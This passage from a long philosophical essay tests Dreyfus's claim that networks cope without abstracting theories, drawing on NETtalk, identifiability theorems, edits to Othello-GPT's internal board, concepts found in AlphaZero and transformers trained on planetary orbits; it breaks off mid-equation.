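If we have seen a network make a mistake, the premise is an observation and the argument is no longer circular. But a network with the theory makes no mistakes, so the mistake alone shows that this one lacked the theory, whatever happens to the hidden units during the correction. The 1988 argument is therefore circular when applied to networks in general, and unnecessary for a network that has just made a mistake.

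By the same reasoning, NETtalk never had the complete theory, because every version made mistakes. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg widened the window to eleven letters, the network got 97.5% of the sounds right in the thousand common words. With a second hidden layer, it reached 91% on the whole dictionary after eleven passes.

Dreyfus gave up the argument and kept its conclusion without contradicting himself. He conceded only that if a network had abstracted the theory, it would need no more correcting, which does not show that any network has a theory. A network that makes no more mistakes might have the theory, but it might also have memorised its training examples, or it might not yet have been given the inputs it would get wrong.

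Dreyfus added that Paul Churchland's analysis of NETtalk, in a 1990 textbook chapter on thinking, "seems vulnerable to the same objection". He cited a page but gave no reasons. Churchland's general view isn't obviously open to this objection. It identifies a network's theory by how the network divides its activity space, and a network divides that space whether or not it makes any more mistakes. If the objection is fair, it must apply to something more specific in that chapter.

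### Teachers who correct right answers

The principle that a true theory needs no further correction assumes that the training targets are always right, and some of NETtalk's were not. Sejnowski and Rosenberg noticed that some of the network's "errors" on the first-grader's speech corrected inconsistencies in the transcript. The child pronounced the same word in several ways and dropped or changed sounds where words met. When the network gave the regular pronunciation where the transcript had a slip, training pushed the network towards the slip.

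Suppose an output unit should be on for a certain window, its activity is 0.95, and the transcript wrongly has it off one time in twenty. On the nineteen correct examples, the difference from the target is 0.05, which is within the margin of 0.1 that NETtalk ignored, so the weights don't change. On the wrong example the difference is 0.95, and training pulls the activity down. Once the activity falls below 0.9, the nineteen correct examples push it back up, and together they outweigh the wrong one. The activity stays around 0.9, so training keeps correcting the weights even though the unit's answer is right every time.

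Whether the network or the transcript is wrong also depends on the domain. If this child drops a consonant, a transcript that records it is wrong about standard English but right about how the child talks. Someone who says NETtalk needed correcting has to specify which of the two it was supposed to have a theory of.

A network can also lack information that the right answer depends on. "Read" has one vowel in the present tense and another in the past. When its *e* is at the centre of NETtalk's window, the window contains the whole word and the last letter of the word before, which will rarely settle the tense. The target vowel can therefore differ between identical windows. If the two vowels are equally common, squared error is lowest when the output units that distinguish them are at 0.5. Each "read" then produces an error of 0.5 in those units, in one direction or the other. Training would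 therefore keep correcting even a network that had learned everything seven letters can reveal about pronunciation.

Dreyfus himself gave another counterexample a few pages before the note. When oil exporters set off the energy crisis of 1973, the right responses to many economic situations changed, and he remarked that even a network's human trainer might not have known the new ones. A network with a true theory of the old conditions would have needed retraining. A rationalist could reply that a complete theory would have covered both periods, but we credit phoneticians with a theory of how English sounds now, and we don't expect them to predict how it will sound in 2100.

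### Exceptions

In this sentence, Dreyfus also conflates correct features with correct answers. He defines a theory as a set of features and a rule that turns them into a response, so a network can have the right features but an incomplete rule.

The *f* in "of" stands for /v/, which it does in no other English word. Rosenberg found that NETtalk learned this exception along with the regular cases. Suppose a network has so far learned only that *f* stands for /f/. One hidden unit is on whenever the middle letter is *f*, and it turns on the output unit for /f/ through a weight of 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The teacher now corrects the network on "of".

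A second hidden unit can handle the exception. It has a weight of 1 from each of four inputs: a word boundary two places to the left, an *o* one place to the left, an *f* in the middle, and a word boundary on the right. With a threshold of 3.5, it comes on only if all four are present. "Of" gives it a total of 4. The first *f* of "off" gives it only 3, because another *f* stands where the right-hand boundary should be. The unit has a weight of −1 to the output for /f/ and a weight of 1 to the output for /v/. For "of", the /f/ output receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, while /v/ comes on. The original hidden unit still responds to the same windows. It detects a real feature of English spelling, and the mistake was in the rule that used it.

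Back-propagation would spread the change over many more weights, so a real correction would be messier. The example shows only that a network can need correcting even when none of its features were wrong.

A theory can't be patched like this indefinitely. A network that needed a separate unit for every word would have a pronouncing dictionary and no theory. The commercial system DECtalk kept its exceptions in a table, apart from its rules. NETtalk uses the same 80 hidden units for exceptions and regularities, so we can't tell from its design whether a given correction added an exception or revised a rule.

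### Corrections after right answers

In many modern networks, weights change even when the answer is right and the teacher is right too. These networks give each possible answer a probability, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct answer})$$

The error signal sent back from each output is its target minus its probability. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the signal for that answer is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. At 0.99 it is 0.01. It never reaches zero, because the formula for the probabilities can't give any answer exactly 1. NETtalk's builders had avoided this with their margin, under which an output of 0.9 that should have been 1 would have produced no error signal. They wanted to keep the network from overlearning what it already did well.

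Language models get larger corrections, because the next word in a text is rarely certain. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "mat" 70% of the time and "rug" 30% of the time, and that a model gives exactly those probabilities. When the text has "mat", the signal for "mat" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When it has "rug", the signal for "mat" is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The average is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

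So each time the phrase comes up, training adjusts even a model whose predictions match these odds exactly, and the adjustments cancel only on average. A better version of Dreyfus's principle would be that corrections don't move a network with the true theory in any consistent direction. That is very plausible if the teacher is accurate and the domain doesn't change. But under this version, we can't infer from a single correction that the network was wrong about anything.

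### No mistakes, wrong features

A network could stop making mistakes without having the true theory, even if every network with the theory also stopped making them. Suppose a unit controls a burglar alarm and has three on/off inputs, which represent whether a sensor has detected movement, whether the owner is at home, and whether it is dark. The alarm should sound when there is movement and the owner is out. The training examples come from times when the owner was either out or asleep, so none of them includes movement with the owner at home.

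| Pattern | In the training set? | Should the alarm sound? | Does a unit for "first input" fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0-0 | yes | no | no |
| 0-0-1 | yes | no | no |
| 0-1-0 | yes | no | no |
| 0-1-1 | yes | no | no |
| 1-0-0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-0-1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-1-0 | no | no | yes |
| 1-1-1 | no | no | yes |

A unit with weights 2, 0 and 0 and a threshold of 1 fires whenever there is movement. It gets all six training patterns right, so an on/off learning rule would never change its weights. But it will also fire when the person moving is the owner. Changing the second weight to −2 gives the true rule, "first and not second", but no training pattern would produce that change. Which of the two rules a network learns depends on its starting weights.

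Four rules fit these six patterns, since the unit may or may not fire for each of the two missing patterns. A single unit can carry out any of the four. Every further missing pattern doubles the number of rules that fit.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, tell a well-known story with the same moral. The army trained a network to tell photographs of a wood with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same wood without them. The network also classified photographs held back from training correctly, but it failed completely on a fresh set. Somebody eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the story a legend, so it illustrates the point but isn't evidence for it. Unlike the alarm example, it shows how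 a network can pass a test on new examples because they share an accident, in this case the weather, with the old ones.

The brothers concluded that even tens of thousands of training cases leave a network's many adjustable weights undetermined. Networks that agree on all the training cases may therefore differ "completely" on new ones, they wrote, so there is little reason to trust any of them. They suspected that the successes people talked about came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on extra test cases.

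This is too strong for NETtalk. Rosenberg's network got 90% of the sounds right in 1,000 words it had not been trained on. If a second network, trained from different starting weights, did equally well on the same words, each would get 10% of the sounds wrong, so both would be right on at least 80%, even if their mistakes never overlapped. Networks that generalise well must agree on most new cases from the same source. The brothers' worry is still reasonable for cases from other sources, and for what goes on inside the networks.

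### What identical outputs settle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect knowledge of a system's outputs would determine it. The weights of a network are not identifiable, because exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Two networks can therefore agree on every possible input, including those neither has been given, and still have different weights. But Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, the activity of the last hidden layer is identifiable up to a linear map.

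Their theorem covers networks that turn their last hidden layer into probabilities in the standard way. Let $f(x)$ be the list of hidden activities for input $x$, with $M$ numbers in it, and let $g(y)$ be the list of weights leading to answer $y$. The probability of that answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Most classifiers and language models have this form. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other removes the sum at the bottom, and taking the logarithm leaves

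$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)$$

If a second network with activities $f'$ and weights $g'$ gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, and therefore

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)$$

Each pair of answers gives one such equation, so $M$ independent pairs give enough equations to solve for the $M$ numbers in $f'(x)$. The solution is $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where the matrix $A$ depends only on the output weights and is therefore the same for every input. Any feature that we can read from one network as a weighted sum of its hidden activities can then be read from the other in the same way.

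The proof gets its equations from the classifier's possible answers, so a classifier with $M$ hidden units in its last layer must have at least $M+1$ of them. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because it chooses among about 50,000 words and word fragments, many more than it has units in that layer. Rosenberg's version of NETtalk had 80 hidden units and would have needed 81 answers, but it had only 55. NETtalk's outputs didn't compete for probability as the theorem requires, but similar arithmetic applies. If two original NETtalks had identical outputs, the total inputs to their 26 output units would also be identical. That gives only 26 equations for 80 unknown activities, so most of the hidden activity could still differ.

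A linear map also preserves less than one might expect. For example, two networks might each have two units in the last hidden layer and three possible answers. The units' activity may be negative, as in many modern networks. The output weights for the three answers are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the second.

| Input | First network | Second network | Totals for the three answers, in both |
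|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Q | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 |
| R | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0, 1, 0 |

The two networks' outputs are identical. But in the first network P is 1.00 from R and 1.41 from Q, and in the second these distances are swapped, so P's nearest neighbour is R in the first and Q in the second. The theorem therefore supports looking for features along directions, as a linear probe does, but not Churchland's use of distances, since these can differ even between networks that give the same outputs for every input.

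Real training never meets the condition that outputs match exactly on every input. But Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks and found that the last layers in each pair came closer to being linear maps of one another with larger networks, more data and longer training.

### Why nearly identical outputs may not be enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent features.

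A small example shows how their construction works. Two networks classify pictures as cat, dog, car or truck. Each has two units in its last hidden layer and places the four kinds of picture at the four compass points, at distance 1 from the origin. The output weights for each answer point in the same direction as its pictures. Clockwise from north, the order is cat, dog, car, truck in the first network and cat, car, dog, truck in the second. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because a linear map that leaves north in place must also leave south in place, and the car pictures move from south to east.

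The probabilities for a picture of a cat depend on the length of the output weights:

| Answer | First network, length 3 | Second network, length 3 | First network, length 6 | Second network, length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Dog | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
| Car | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 |
| Truck | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Both networks give the right answer, and their outputs become almost the same as the weights grow. They differ only in which wrong answers they make more likely. But the theorem of Roeder and colleagues depends on ratios of probabilities, and the networks' ratios move further apart as the weights grow. The first network gives "dog" 20 times the probability that the second does when the weights have length 3, and about 400 times when they have length 6. This barely affects the usual measures of error,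 because the probabilities are so small.

Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks on this principle. When they increased the length of the weights from 3 to 18, the average divergence between the two networks' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the similarity of their hidden layers never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match. So two networks can both have a training error arbitrarily close to zero and still have quite different features.

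Any network that classifies the pictures correctly has to separate cats from cars. Correct classification doesn't require it to place cats near dogs as well, so this extra order might be evidence that a network has a theory rather than just a list of answers. The construction shows that two networks can both make almost no errors and still differ in whether they have this extra order.

The proof concerns networks designed as difficult cases, so it doesn't show how often training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for natural cases by repeatedly training an image classifier with a two-unit last layer on ten kinds of picture. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and a similarity of 0.55. But these losses are high (guessing would give 2.30), and the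 networks' outputs were far from identical. Fitting ten categories into two dimensions also forces them into a ring, where some will have odd neighbours. Trucks and cars were next to each other in every run, so the arrangement was not arbitrary.

In another experiment, they trained twenty networks of each of several sizes on an artificial task and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had features that were more alike. They also devised a stricter measure of the difference between outputs, which compares logarithms of probabilities and so is sensitive to differences in the probabilities of unlikely answers. If two networks are close enough by this measure, their features must be similar. The image classifiers they trained were too far apart by this measure for that guarantee to apply.

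### Agreement and truth

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers only the last hidden layer, while researchers usually look for features in the middle of a network. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the idea to earlier layers. They assume that training always leads to the same final outputs. The activity in an earlier layer is then the same from run to run, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

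$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\,\Delta$$

Here $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that don't depend on the network, and $1+L$ limits how much the layers above stretch or shrink small distances. If those layers don't change distances, $L$ is 0 and so is the error. If they change distances by up to 1%, the square root is 0.14, and at 50% it is 1.12. The guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows. $L$ is hard to measure in a real network, although several common training techniques are known to keep it small.

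The same paper separates two properties that Dreyfus's phrase "converged on the correct features" combines. Features are statistically identifiable if every training run arrives at the same ones, and structurally identifiable if those features also match the hidden causes that produced the data. Statistical identifiability follows from fairly mild assumptions about the network. Nelson and colleagues had to add assumptions about how the world produced the data to get structural identifiability, and nobody can check those added assumptions by examining the network.

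One of their applications shows why convergence isn't enough. They studied a large model trained on microscope images of cells. Such images carry batch effects, which are differences caused by the day or the equipment rather than the cells. These patterns are as real in the data as the biology, so a model retrained on the same images is likely to find them again. The researchers separated the model's activity into statistically independent components, which let them tell the batch effects from the biological variation, and the model then did much better on new data. But they could identify the biological components only because they already knew something about the experiments.

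So networks that have stopped making mistakes may share their features if there are enough possible answers and the networks' outputs match very closely. We would still have to ask whether these are features of the domain, as we did with the shadows in the wood. Modular addition is an easier case because we know the true theory and can compare the network with it.

### What the Dreyfus brothers still believed

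Hubert Dreyfus still held, cautiously, that research on networks had "so far" tended to support the view that people can cope with a domain without abstracting a theory of it. In their paper on artificial experts, Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave more general grounds for this view, most of them unrelated to hidden units.

They asked what happens when experienced surgeons, teachers or business people deal with a situation that resembles earlier ones without repeating them. Proponents of symbolic AI answered that experts unconsciously apply a theory. The brothers called this very implausible, "although it is not provably mistaken". Experts respond much faster and more easily than beginners working through a problem. They are rarely aware of using a theory, and engineers who tried to extract one from them found the work extremely frustrating. Wherever anyone could check, programs built on such theories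 had not reached the level of real experts. Artificial networks could also behave with some intelligence although nobody could interpret their calculations as applying a theory.

Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, had by then come to think that experts remember tens of thousands of situations and look up the ones most similar to the current one. The brothers objected that nobody could say how the expert measures similarity or combines conflicting precedents. They added that networks, and apparently brains, don't store experiences separately.

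They also rejected the idea that expertise comes from trial and error alone, starting from a blank slate. They thought that networks trained that way generalise unpredictably, whereas human experts mostly agree with one another even though each has learned from different cases in a different order. They proposed that experts agree because, as beginners, they all learned the same rules and concepts, which gave their brains similar initial connections. Experience then modifies those connections until no one can recognise the rules in them or describe the changes at a more abstract level than that of brain cells, but the common start keeps experts from differing too much. Someone who wanted an artificial expert should therefore give the network a beginner's concepts before training it on examples.

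The brothers' evidence about speed and awareness is weak. A process can be fast and unconscious and still follow a theory, and they knew that rationalists would give this reply. The failure of rule-based programs is better evidence, but only against the theories that engineers wrote down. Their point about networks is the most relevant, but it assumes that NETtalk's hidden units contain no theory, which is what the dispute about NETtalk was supposed to decide. If the units did contain one, networks would not be an example of intelligence without a theory.

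One of their suggestions helps the other side. They supposed that a chess player's concept of weakness on the king's side is whatever the brain's activity has in common across many such positions, and that it may not be possible to describe this common element more abstractly. But we could identify a pattern that recurs whenever the king's side is weak, much as Rosenberg identified a vowel by averaging hidden activity over many words. If the pattern also determined the player's moves, it would be a good candidate for the kind of higher-order feature that Hubert Dreyfus had asked for, since he didn't require that anyone be able to put it into words.

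Experts may also agree because the domain rewards the same distinctions, however the experts began. Networks trained on modular addition develop similar structure from different starting weights and without any schooling, so a common start isn't always necessary. Separating the two explanations for human skills would require comparing experts who had the usual instruction with experts who taught themselves. If the self-taught experts agreed with the others just as often, schooling could not be the reason.

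## Whether the network uses the features and can apply them to new cases

By Dreyfus's definition, the features in a theory determine the right response. A feature that can be read from the hidden units may not belong to the network's theory, because the output may not depend on it. For example, we could add an 81st hidden unit to NETtalk that comes on whenever the middle letter is a vowel, and give it a weight of 0 to every output unit. A probe could detect vowels perfectly from this unit, but removing it would not change the sounds the network produces.

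Training rarely produces weights of exactly 0, but a feature can have no effect on the output even when every weight is nonzero, because its effects through different hidden units can cancel. For example, if an output unit has weights of 1 and −1 from two hidden units, raising both activities by 0.3 leaves its total input unchanged. NETtalk has 80 hidden units and 26 output units, so its hidden activities can change in at least 54 independent ways without changing any output.

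### Editing the board inside an Othello network

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the hidden activity and checking whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

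In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network has 25 million weights, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it also predicted legal moves on unfamiliar branches of the game, so it was not just recalling games.

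The test has five steps:

1. Train a probe to read the contents of each square from the hidden activity.
2. Choose a position and one square to change.
3. Work out from the rules which moves would be legal on the changed board.
4. Alter the hidden activity until the probe reads the changed board, but leave the list of moves alone.
5. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the predicted moves with those from step 3.

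An Othello game can start with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, with columns lettered from the left and rows numbered from the top. Black plays D3, which traps the disc on D4 and turns it black. White now has three legal moves, including C3. If the experimenter edits the encoded board so that D4 is white again, C3 stops being legal because it no longer traps anything, but three other squares become legal. For instance, a white disc on D2 would now trap the black disc on D3. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so an ideal network would give every legal move the same probability.

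| Square | Ideal probability on the real board | Ideal probability on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| E3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| D2 | 0 | 1/5 |
| D6 | 0 | 1/5 |
| F4 | 0 | 1/5 |

If the output didn't depend on the encoded board, the network would still predict C3, C5 and E3, making four errors, one illegal move and three missing legal ones. No real game can reach the edited board, since black's first move always turns a disc, so the network can't have memorised the answer.

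Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 1,000 cases. The network's predictions followed the edited board instead of the real one, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one case they show in detail, they turned the disc on C4 black, and the predicted moves had no errors before or after the edit. The first edit, at the fifth layer, did not last because the next layer switched C4 back. The change stayed when they repeated the edit at later layers.

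A failed edit is weak evidence that a network ignores a feature, because later layers may restore the feature. A successful edit here is stronger evidence that the network uses the feature, because the prediction is so specific. Random damage to the activity might well remove C3 from the list, but would be very unlikely to also add exactly D2, D6 and F4.

At first, researchers could read the board only with nonlinear probes, which are more flexible than a weighted sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in 2023. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so its code reverses with every move and no single direction stands for "black". When the researchers relabelled the squares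 this way, linear probes worked, and simple edits along the probes' directions changed the moves the network predicted. The researchers had started with the categories people use for the board and hadn't thought of the equally good set that the network used.

### How much of the board the network needs

An editing test like this can detect only the parts of the board that affect the next move. After black's D3, for example, white would have the same three legal moves if D3 were empty. A network that confused these two boards would make no mistakes at this point. It might not need to store D3 for later either, because it receives the whole list of moves again at every turn.

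Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the true board. The networks seemed to recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

They also gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on 100 labelled examples at a time. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board, and it should often give different labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An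 untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello had made the network worse at distinguishing boards, and the boards it confused tended to have the same legal moves.

This doesn't contradict the editing test. Othello-GPT's activity contained the board and its predictions depended on it, but a network trained on a new task may rely on a cruder grouping. Vafa and colleagues' networks were also less accurate to begin with, and their top prediction was legal only about 90% of the time. The cruder grouping matters for Dreyfus's question because it is close to having one feature for each set of answers, which would not be a theory of Othello.

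### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Dreyfus asked whether a trained chess network would detect features such as unbalanced pawn structure. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a good case to study because it learned by playing against itself, without human feedback on its moves. It combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues found that the network encodes concepts similar to those of human players.

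Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested for known concepts by looking for directions along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it. On positions the researchers hadn't used to find the directions, the position with the concept scored higher in 99% of pairs for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic exercises, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. A random direction would order about half the pairs correctly. The 99% figure is unsurprising, since the network's input already gives the pieces' locations.

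All these percentages measure whether a concept is present in the network. To test whether the network uses a concept, Schut and colleagues amplified AlphaZero's activity along the concept's direction, and its moves became more like moves that fit the concept.

They then searched for concepts that people don't have. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ such that

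$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the hidden activity in the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ the activity in a rejected one. Among the directions that satisfied this, they preferred those that used few units. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This produces many directions, and some fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on the final version's moves in some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test,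 which favoured concepts that could be reconstructed better from activity in AlphaZero's games than from activity in human games, removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Finally, four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, and then found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to begin regrouping on the other side of the board.

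The student's improvement shows that the positions each concept picks out have something in common that another player can learn. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept's direction, because the student learned from the moves, not from the direction. To show that AlphaZero uses the new directions, researchers would have to amplify them, as Schut and colleagues did with the known ones. The grandmasters' results are also less secure than the student's, because the grandmasters were compared with their own earlier performance.

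Dreyfus had considered features that chess masters already think about and features that no expert could recognise. Grandmasters had to learn the new concepts but could do so from examples, so the concepts fit neither description. A failure to recognise a network's features at first sight is therefore weak evidence that people could never understand them. But Dreyfus also required that positions with the same higher-order features lead to the same move, and none of these experiments shows that AlphaZero's concepts, old or new, are enough to determine its moves.

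### Several explanations for one network

When an edit works as predicted, a different account of the network might have predicted the same result. This problem arises even with XOR, a function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute XOR with two hidden units, turning its output on when unit 1's activity exceeds unit 2's by more than 0.15.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Difference | Output |
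|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0-1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | on |
| 1-0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | on |
| 1-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Two observers can give accounts that both fit every row but swap the meanings of the two hidden units. The first observer counts unit 1 as on above 0.25 and unit 2 as on above 0.6, so unit 1 means "at least one input", unit 2 means "both inputs", and the output is on when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. The second puts the cut-offs at 0.75 and 0.1, so unit 1 means "both inputs", unit 2 means "at least one input", and the output is on when unit 2 is on and unit 1 is off.

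An intervention can decide between the two accounts. If we run the network on 0-1 but give unit 1 the activity it has for 1-1, the difference becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the output stays on. The first account predicts this, while the second predicts that the output will go off.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations of a network to one. They trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. Eighty-five parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also tried to match the hidden units to two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. Both algorithms fit, in 159 ways altogether, and each match correctly predicted the result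 of every swap of activity.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and level of detail but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible in this sense. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

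XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations dropped, at least up to four gates. An explanation of Othello-GPT has to predict the legal moves for a huge number of boards, which should rule out far more alternatives. But nobody can list all the alternatives for a network of that size, so researchers can't be sure that only one explanation remains.

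How much it matters that several accounts can fit the same network depends on the claim. If they all predict what the network will do after an edit, any of them may be good enough for controlling it. Physicists don't conclude that classical mechanics has no theory just because its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities while making the same predictions. A claim that a particular unit stands for a particular feature is much more vulnerable, because another account may assign that unit a different role.

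### NETtalk on new words

A theory should also give the right response in new situations. To test this, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a version of NETtalk with 120 hidden units on the thousand most common English words, then ran it on the full 20,012-word dictionary without further training. It got 77% of the sounds right. The dictionary includes the thousand training words, on which the network scored 98%, so its accuracy on new words was probably about 76%.

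A version with two hidden layers of 80 units scored 80% on the dictionary. It had about as many weights and did no better on the training words (97%), so two networks can perform almost equally well on their training data but differ on new cases.

Dreyfus reported that critics credited listeners with repairing NETtalk's errors, and the critics had a point about intelligibility. If a network gets 77% of the sounds right and its mistakes fall independently on each letter, it will get only 16% of seven-letter words entirely right, so listeners have a lot to repair. But neither the 77% nor the earlier 78% on the child's speech depends on listeners.

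The network did considerably better on new words when it was trained on more examples. The *NetTalk Corpus*, which describes the data for other researchers, mentions a later unpublished experiment in which Sejnowski used an eleven-letter window and 18,000 training words. Training stopped when the network got about 94% of the sounds right, and it then scored 92% on the remaining 2,000 words. The gap in accuracy between training words and new words had shrunk from about 22 points to 2. The wider window may have contributed, but the network had clearly learned regularities that extend to most of the dictionary.

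These tests all used new words from the same dictionary and required the same kind of answer. A network could pass them by learning many local spelling patterns. A harder test is whether it can use what it has learned for a different task.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues designed such a test around the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's theory explained the ellipses and also answered questions about other things, such as the force on a planet:

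$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variance in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. When they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor.

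In a larger test, they trained it on forces from about 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't include the distance $r$. The same procedure found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

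A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network may have been unable to infer the mass from the path. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues supplied the true force at two points on every test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was wrong again.

In one of two replies that appeared in February 2026, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued that the extra training used by Vafa and colleagues had destroyed the physics it was supposed to reveal. They trained a linear probe to estimate force from an orbit network, leaving the network's weights unchanged. In 50 tests on unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe on the raw input and 0.05 for a probe on a network that had received the extra training.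 In that network, information about speed and distance had become harder to read, while information about mass had not. The extra training data came from our solar system, where the star's mass never varies, so training on it did little to preserve the network's more general knowledge.

Internò and colleagues make a good case that further training is an unreliable way to measure what a network already contains. It can also overstate what the network contains. On simulations of exploding stars, where their networks had failed to learn the dynamics, the correlation rose from about 0.2 for the probe to 0.71 after further training, so the training had added knowledge. But a probe can only detect whether a network contains information about the force. The network may not use that information to predict orbits or to learn a new task from a few examples.

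In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network might have learned a different theory. They traced part of the problem to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could see.

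With only two positions, a network can hardly avoid computing the force. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

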